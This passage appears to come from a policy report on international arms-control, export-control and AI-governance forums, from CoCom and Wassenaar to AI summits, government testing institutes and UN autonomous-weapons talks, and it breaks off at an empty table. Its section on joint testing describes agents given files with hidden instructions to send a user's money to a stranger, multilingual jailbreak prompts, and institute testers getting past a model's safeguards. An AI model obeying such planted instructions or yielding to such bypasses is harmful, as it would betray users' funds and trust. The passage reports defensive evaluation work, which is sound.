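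Von Wagner in 1992 and Tibor Tóth in 2001 each replaced a bracketed draft with a complete compromise text that needed consensus to pass. The United States accepted von Wagner's text within about a month and rejected Tóth's after four months. By 1992, American and Soviet leaders had already made the largest concessions themselves, and companies had tried out inspections. Tóth had neither advantage, so skilful drafting could do much less for him.

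The Geneva forum made the most difference between 1984 and 1992. It kept a record of what delegations had agreed, gave technical experts somewhere to work while political relations were poor, and let countries without chemical weapons help write rules they would have to follow. The American-Soviet agreement of 1990 was simpler and covered most of the world's chemical weapons, but it never entered into force. The United States and Russia instead destroyed their weapons under the Convention.

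## Export-control groups and consultations

Governments that supply sensitive goods agree on what to control through four groups. One is the Australia Group, which developing countries attacked in the talks on both biological and chemical weapons. The others cover nuclear goods, missiles, and conventional arms together with dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses). All four are plurilateral, and no treaty binds their members to the control lists. China belongs only to the nuclear group, so the United States has also had to deal with China directly about US technology sales there.

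### Lists, licences and refusals

Experts from the member governments agree on a list that describes each item by a measurable property, such as the power of a laser. Each government then writes the list into its own law, and companies must apply for a licence before exporting anything on it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group for arms and dual-use goods, working groups settle the technical details before the yearly plenary, usually held in December, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Members adopt changes by consensus.

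A shared list does not stop one country from selling what another has refused to sell. Suppose France denies a licence for a highly sensitive laser because it suspects that the buyer builds missiles, and the buyer then orders the same laser from Italy. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, France reports its refusal to the other members, but the founding document says each licence remains "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Italy may approve the sale but has to tell the others within 60 days, according to the copy published by FAS. In the Australia Group, members would expect Italy to consult France before approving the sale. In CoCom, the Western export-control group during the Cold War, France could have blocked an Italian sale to the Soviet Union.

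| Group | Started | What prompted it | Russia | China | Can members block each other's exports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, closed in 1994 | The Cold War | Target | Target | Yes |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test | Member | Member since 2004 | No |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's chemical weapons | Outside | Outside | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of CoCom | Member | Outside | No |

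### CoCom and the propeller machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met discreetly in Paris and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States objected most often, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it opposed almost all exceptions for the Soviet Union during most of the 1980s. Its allies complained but stayed because they depended on American protection and traded far more with the United States than with the Soviet bloc.

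The veto worked only if companies described their exports honestly. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four huge machines for milling ship propellers. More accurately shaped propellers make less noise, so submarines are harder to find. CoCom's rules barred the sale, but the company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a much simpler model. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls, also under a misleading description.

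In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company that arranged Toshiba Machine's deal, reported it in a letter to CoCom. The committee had no investigators, so it referred the letter to Japan, whose trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japan investigated properly only after American officials pressed it to, and police raided Toshiba Machine in 1987.

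Governments then moved quickly to repair the controls. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and a Japanese court convicted two Toshiba Machine managers. Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff, and Norway tightened its law. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. In 1988 CoCom's members agreed to shorten their list and enforce it more strictly. Nobody knows how much the sale helped the Soviet navy, which had begun building quieter submarines before the machines arrived.

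The committee in Paris did not find the breach and could not punish it. But Toshiba had to take American penalties seriously because it sold far more in the United States than it could hope to sell in the Soviet Union.

### Wassenaar's looser rules

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union dissolved. Its members began talks on a successor in November 1993, closed CoCom the following March and agreed on the successor in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new group admitted Russia and several of its former allies. It named no target countries, and the United States could not persuade its allies to keep a veto over one another's sales.

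The disadvantage of giving up that veto became clear in the chip trade. In 2005 the acting head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, told a congressional commission that all Wassenaar members controlled the same chip-making equipment. But suppliers outside the United States often got licences for China much faster. American companies held about half of a Chinese market worth $2.73 billion a year, and competitors were ready to take their orders.

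The Wassenaar Arrangement has kept its control lists up to date for thirty years, and few arms treaties have done that with anything so technical. Members still disagree about particular buyers, and nobody checks how strictly each government issues licences.

### Two groups formed after a shock

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year, Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and four other suppliers began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union joined because it had as much reason as the United States to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1978 the group, by then fifteen states, published common guidelines for nuclear exports. After inspectors found Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the group added controls on dual-use goods such as precision machine tools.

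The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. In 2008 the United States persuaded the others to exempt India from the requirement that buyers accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. Since 2016, however, China has blocked India's bid to join.

The Australia Group began after UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies, often legally. Several governments had already restricted such sales, but their lists differed, so an Iraqi buyer could look for a country that still allowed the sale. Australia brought fifteen of these governments together in June 1985. The group later added biological agents and equipment to its controls, and it now has 43 members, including the European Union.

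In both cases the shock did more than the forum to produce agreement. But a small group of suppliers could act within about a year, while the Geneva conference needed seven more years to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention. Acting that quickly meant that buyers had no part in writing the rules.

### How Wassenaar listed "intrusion software"

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found that European companies had sold spying software to repressive governments. Britain proposed an export control, and in December 2013 Wassenaar's members added "intrusion software" to their control list. They defined it as software designed both to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections and to extract data, change data, or make a program follow outside instructions.

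Members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology (know-how) for developing it, but not the software itself. They wanted to regulate the companies that sold spying systems without requiring a licence from everyone who carried a virus on a laptop.

Security researchers pointed out that the same wording covered their work. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in an American company's router. To prove it, she writes a small program that makes the router carry out her commands, and she wants to send the company an explanation of how the program works. The explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might need a licence before sending it, and criminals could exploit the flaw while she waited. Wassenaar does not control information that is already public, so she could avoid the licence by publishing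 the flaw, but that would be far more dangerous than telling only the company.

The Commerce Department proposed strict American rules in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Companies that test their clients' defences said they would need licences to share tools with their own foreign staff. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because it was not sure it could meet the export rules in time.

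The United States then asked the other members to reopen the entry and included security specialists in its delegation, such as Katie Moussouris, who had set up programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. It won few changes in 2016. In December 2017, members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and limited the part on systems to those that command and control intrusion software. The United States did not publish its own version until October 2021.

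The original control had some use. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the control. But correcting the wording took four years, because every change needed the same consensus as the original entry. Members had technical experts in 2013, but too few knew how people find and report security flaws. People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour also write and share methods of attack, and a careless control on those methods would affect them first.

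### Chip-making tools after 2022

Modern chip factories use light to project patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light for the smallest features. These machines were on the Wassenaar control list, and from 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML ship one to China. Older deep ultraviolet machines, which can also make quite advanced chips, were not restricted in the same way.

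In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Its companies would have lost orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors if those governments had not followed. Officials of the three countries met in Washington under President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and reached an understanding in January 2023 that was never published. Japan and the Netherlands then each wrote their own regulation, neither of which named China. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment from July, and the Netherlands extended its controls to its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines from September.

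The talks took only a few months because three governments could cover most of the important equipment and Sullivan could speak for the president. Wassenaar would have been a poor venue because Russia could have blocked the listing. But the understanding created no standing body or public text to settle what it covered. By October 2023 the United States had extended its own rules to some older ASML machines, and the Netherlands took over licensing them in September 2024.

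Russia's use of the consensus rule since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has pushed other members in the same direction. Russia has blocked several additions to Wassenaar's list, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It has also kept out new members, including Montenegro (The Geopost, *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, 2025). American and European officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR (2024), a trade publication.

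Governments have mostly kept Wassenaar while adopting controls outside it. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy and other EU members adopted national lists for new technologies, which differed in wording and coverage, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *EU updates dual-use control list*. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one EU member may apply controls from another's list. In September 2024 the United States began waiving licences for some new items, including quantum computers, when they are exported to countries with matching controls.

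The European Union went further in 2025, when its members committed, as members of Wassenaar, to control items that Russia had blocked, and the Commission added these to the EU's common list as the "500 series". Britain adopted similar entries that December, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). This resembles how Australia took the test-ban text to New York in 1996, but governments lost less by changing venue this time because like-minded suppliers could make the controls effective without Russia.

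### The position in late 2026

Wassenaar still functions for less contested goods. Its 42 members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and dropped some temperature sensors at their December 2025 plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). None of the changes the chair listed concerned chips or the tools used to make them. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

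In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips and more chip-making equipment to the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The additions reflected Wassenaar's decisions and the extra commitments by EU members. The regulation was published on 19 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

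The United States has meanwhile relied more on pressure. The Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models in June and, in November 2026, issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

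A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would put similar pressure on allies. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), they would have 150 days to adopt controls on chip-making equipment comparable to the American ones, and if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own controls to their companies. The bill would cover servicing machines as well as selling them. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026).

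The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, his government would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Supporters had attached the bill to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego said it needed changes and might be delayed until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

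Congress may be able to force the Dutch to comply, as it forced changes on Toshiba in the 1980s. But Japan and Norway had already agreed in CoCom not to sell the Soviet Union machines for making propellers, and Congress was punishing companies that broke that rule. The Netherlands never agreed to the controls in the MATCH Act. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, went to Beijing in November 2026, and the Dutch and Chinese governments reaffirmed their consultations on export controls. If Washington pushes too hard, allies may follow the letter of its rules but become less willing to report evasion or agree to further restrictions.

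### American visits to Chinese buyers

Supplier groups decide what to control, but a supplier also has to find out what happens to the goods after delivery. American officials therefore make end-use visits to foreign buyers. An official might go to a factory outside Shanghai to check that a machine tool is still there and is making car parts, not missile parts. Such a visit needs the Chinese government's cooperation.

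American officials began making these checks in China after President Clinton's Beijing summit in June 1998. The U.S. Department of Commerce had completed 100 of them by the end of his administration, but Chinese officials often obstructed its teams. Checks were rare in other countries too. According to *Export Controls* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, the department approved 26,340 licences for dual-use exports between 2000 and 2002, 28 percent of them to countries of concern such as China, India and Russia, and checked only a few of these.

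In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for the visits and on consultations when problems arose. They announced the understanding at a meeting of their joint trade commission, which also dealt with textiles and trade promotion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2004) presented the understanding as a way to increase high-technology exports to China. The bargain was that Chinese buyers who passed a check could obtain more licensed goods. The two ministries were well placed to make it because both wanted the trade.

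The arrangement worked at first. The Americans had more than 20 urgent visits waiting, according to USINFO (2004), a US government news service. USINFO's *Excerpt* (2004) reports that by October Kenneth Juster, the under secretary in charge, said his teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions. Their finding none is weak evidence that no diversions took place, because the teams visited known buyers on an agreed schedule.

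Cooperation did not last. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, said the Chinese ministry routinely restricted the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). By October 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years. The pandemic probably explains part of that gap.

That month the Commerce Department introduced two deadlines. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export to the company. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from many American goods, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Chinese companies soon began asking American officials for checks, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. In the following year the department completed over 130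 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

The end of China's pandemic restrictions must have helped. But Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) shows that a senior American official was already reporting better behaviour on 6 December 2022, just before China lifted most of the restrictions. The deadlines, which gave Chinese companies a reason to press their own ministry for a visit, therefore seem to have made a difference.

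End-use visits can establish whether a particular machine is where its buyer said it would be, but they cannot find chips smuggled through a third country to an undeclared buyer, and they do not settle which goods China may buy. The regular contact also has some value. Jeannette Chu, the senior American export-control attaché in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that the United States learns where China is going in AI by talking to Chinese officials (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

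### The information exchange of 2023

In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, set up an information exchange on export-control enforcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the exchange would reduce misunderstanding of American policy. China's commerce ministry said the two sides would explain their systems to each other, according to Asia News Network's *US and China to discuss export controls*. Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary responsible for enforcement, led the American side at the first meeting in Beijing on 29 August.

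China mainly wanted the United States to relax its chip controls. Raimondo ruled that out in advance, saying "We are not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security" (PBS, *U.S., China agree to talk export controls*). Axelrod could explain how a company might get off a list or what evidence his office needed, but he could not change the underlying policy.

Two years later the United States did bargain over its controls, in much higher-level talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The United States had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms on the list, and China had announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. After President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, each government suspended its measure for a year. Because the two governments have left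 chip controls out of their AI dialogue, any further bargain over chips will probably have to come from trade talks like these.

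## AI summits, UN bodies and the network of government testing institutes

Trade talks can determine who may buy AI chips, but not how to test the models trained on them. Governments have discussed testing at a series of summits, in a network of their own testing institutes and in older bodies such as the United Nations and the G7. By late 2026 these venues had produced declarations, scientific reports, company promises, shared test methods and a treaty on human rights, but no firm rule that outsiders must test a powerful model before its release.

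### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China, which sent a vice-minister of science and technology, was among them. The declaration did not commit anyone to act, but the United States and China had agreed on a description of the danger.

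A smaller group did the more practical work on the second day, when about ten governments and the leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of this group. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for it.

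| Summit | Who endorsed the main declaration | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese firms. Each promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below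 that level.

About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by early 2025, but none of the Chinese signatories had. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to judge, because each company sets its own threshold and could raise it just before a release without technically breaking the promise.

The companies also promised to be open about their testing. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. Some 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment, which Google denied. The parliamentarians could only write an open letter, because the summit had created no standing body to hear complaints.

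The agenda had already begun to move away from safety. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration, which dealt mainly with access to AI and its effects on work and the environment. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. A year later, both countries supported the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit, which covered skills, access, energy and economic growth. Its provisions on trustworthy AI were voluntary.

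President Trump's return to office explains much of the American change, but not all of the summits' drift. France had chosen its broader theme while President Biden was still in office, and India spoke for many countries that worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it. The summits also have no secretariat, so each host could set its own priorities and nobody was responsible for following up on the previous host's.

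### A network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

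The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as "technical organisations" in their 2024 mission statement. They can agree on how to run a test but cannot promise that their governments will act on the result. The founders chose this gap between expertise and authority, and it probably made the network much easier to set up.

China is not a member of the network. Several Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025, but it has not joined. Australia therefore ran the network's Mandarin tests independently, and Canadian staff wrote its analysis of Cantonese. The network can learn a good deal from this work about how models behave in Chinese, but nothing about how Chinese developers test their own models.

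At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The trade publication MLex highlighted the missing word in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dropping it from the network's name may have helped keep the United States in the network. All ten founders were still members in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance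 on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What the joint exercises found

The network has published three joint testing exercises, all meant mainly to improve the methods of testing.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | One model on school mathematics, reading and general knowledge | United States, Britain and Singapore |
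| Second, 2025 | Two models' safeguards in ten languages | Singapore |
| Third, 2025 | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data, and their hacking skills | Singapore and Britain |

In the first exercise, the three institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare their choices, as NIST recorded. They found that small differences in method could change the results. If an agreement depended on test scores, two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed.

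The second exercise used almost 700 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The institutes translated them from English into nine other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though generally within 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

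Agents proved harder to test. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as those for reading files or sending payments. In one type of task, the user made a harmless request, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction. In other tasks, the user asked for something criminal, and the agent had to refuse. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger of the two models passed about 46 percent of the time on average across languages, and the smaller one about 23 percent.

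The other cases may include failures that were not dangerous, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it could not operate the tools or refused a harmless request. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The tools were simulated, which a few agents noticed, and the reported results come from a single run of each test.

The more useful finding is that AI models often disagreed with human markers when judging the test results. Testers would like models to do the marking because people cannot read every step that thousands of agents take. Depending on the language, one judging model disagreed with human markers in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. In one task, the judging models classed as harmless a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so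 an international testing scheme that relied on automatic marking would be least reliable for speakers of these languages, who are among the people with the least influence over it.

The institutes also had very unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced what each of the ten did in all three exercises and found that the leaders also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but the published reports do not show it running a model. They do not show Canada running one either, so money alone does not explain the division of work. Nor do they show whether either country preferred this arrangement. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise and get direct access to the models.

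The official reports do not list the United States among the participants in the second or third exercise. It remained in the network, however. The Australian government recorded its attendance at a directors' meeting in July 2025, and testers in the third exercise used software that CAISI, the US institute, had written for one of the hacking benchmarks. Most leading AI companies are American, so the exercises went ahead without the institute best placed to obtain their unreleased models.

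### Joint tests before release

The United States and Britain had a closer arrangement. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum in which their institutes agreed to develop common methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. That August the American institute reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

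The first model that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested together before release was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its skills in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get past its safeguards with publicly known techniques, which worked in most of the American tests. The testing was not fully joint, because the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and then shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

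Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the US and UK AI safety institutes published their findings four weeks later. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) states that the testing took place during "a limited period of pre-deployment access". US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) uses the same words about a model that OpenAI released that December. The short period is a serious limitation, because a patient attacker might still get a dangerous answer that testers failed to get in a few weeks.

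Neither institute could delay a release, whatever its tests found. The company decided when to give the testers access and whether to act on their findings. The governments had not agreed on the score at which a model would be considered too dangerous to release.

Voluntary testing can still make a product safer. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a known method of hijacking AI agents, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate, since the flaws were easy to fix and would have embarrassed it. Voluntary cooperation would be much harder to sustain if a test threatened to delay a profitable model, which none of the published joint tests did.

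### The G7, the Council of Europe and the UN

Several older organisations have also taken up AI. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct with eleven recommended actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before and after release and publicly reporting their limits. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, began collecting companies' answers to a common questionnaire about the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them. Companies otherwise describe their safety work in their own terms, so the common questions help readers compare what companies say they do.

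The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

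The treaty's members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when their public authorities use AI. They can choose how to deal with private companies, and they need not apply the treaty to national security work. The treaty also calls on them to require testing before a system's first use, but only "as appropriate". Leaving each government to decide what was appropriate helped the negotiators include so many states. The obligation is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, and a government could meet it without changing how its companies release their most powerful models.

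The UN moved more slowly but included all its member states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research without recommending particular policies, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

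In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach. It could not block the appointment because the Assembly decides by majority. But the panel has no right to inspect unreleased models, and the companies that could give it access are mostly American. The majority on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission had a similar weakness in 1946.

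In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed another venue, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to share AI with developing countries. China put more emphasis on access to the technology than on checking what developers do, so the proposal differs from an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA. Many governments may find that emphasis attractive, but the United States, which objected even to a UN panel of scientists, is unlikely to join an organisation based in China.

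### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

States have negotiated about AI in weapons for longer than about any other AI issue. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss machines that can select and attack targets without human control. The convention has 128 members, who decide by consensus. Most countries want a treaty, but some of the leading military powers do not, and the consensus rule means they can block one.

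A group of government experts worked for three years under a cautious mandate set in 2023. The group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the convention's members met in November to decide what to do next.

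Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules for AI weapons. Nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia held up the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the rest of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the wording is detailed.

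| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with the main terms in brackets and weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
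| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept it, which can be enough to block a decision. The United States also worked to weaken the text, according to Løvold, and campaigners blamed both countries.

The members now have until 2028 to draft an instrument, but they have not settled its legal force. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The new mandate's wording is some progress, since it covers the instrument itself and the old one covered only the elements of an instrument. But that is very little to show for more than twelve years of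 meetings, and any member can still block the result.

The consensus rule weakened the outcome. It gave Russia a reason to wait, because the majority had to keep offering concessions to get any text at all. But the same convention's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the same rule. The major powers had decided they could do without those lasers, whereas Russia and the United States want to keep developing autonomous weapons.

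Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may now negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and they finished it the following year. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of mines for many years. In 2025 several countries near Russia began to withdraw because they thought they might need mines against an army not bound by the ban. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers could face the same pressure, probably sooner, because its members would be giving up a technology that their rivals were still improving.

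### The case for and against universal forums

One argument for including every state is legitimacy. Companies in a few countries build the most capable models, but people everywhere use them and would suffer from a serious accident. Neither the G7 nor the ten-member testing network includes China or India. Governments that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it or to believe it serves anyone but its authors. Buyers of sensitive goods made a similar complaint about the export-control groups.

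Countries without leading AI companies can also contribute knowledge. Kenya wrote the phishing and impersonation tasks for the third exercise. The automatic scoring models performed badly in Hindi and Telugu, and the testers needed fluent speakers to discover the errors. India, which has the most speakers of both languages, does not belong to the network. These examples support broad participation in testing, but they do not show that every state should vote on whether a particular model is released.

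Speed is the main argument on the other side. World leaders called for a UN scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed its members seventeen months later. The American and British institutes tested two new models within eight months of signing their memorandum. Companies release new models every few months, so if a forum takes two years to agree on a test, the test may be obsolete by then.

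Large meetings also tend to settle for whatever the most reluctant member will accept. The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many supporters as the one from Bletchley Park and contained much less about catastrophic risk, though part of that difference comes from the host's priorities and the change of government in Washington rather than the number of supporters. A universal forum can also decide by vote instead of consensus, as the General Assembly did when it outvoted the United States on the scientific panel.

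Majority voting works well enough for appointing scientists, who can do much of their work from published research, but it would not work for testing unreleased models, which requires the consent of the companies that own them or of a government that can compel those companies. A small forum can get this consent more easily, but it covers fewer developers. The American and British institutes could get early access to Claude and o1, but their agreement gave them no access to models from Chinese developers. Their governments would have to obtain that access from China, which has so far discussed AI risks with the United States mainly in separate bilateral talks.

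## United States-China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have twice tried to start regular government talks on AI. Diplomats and White House security officials ran the first attempt, which produced a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The second grew out of the 2026 trade negotiations, so the US Treasury leads it. The two attempts cover much the same subject through different agencies, but comparing them is imperfect because the US changed presidents and AI models became far more capable in between.

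### One meeting in Geneva

President Biden and President Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government then published its own account. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The table shows who took part and what they raised, based on reports by Geopolitechs and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

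| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
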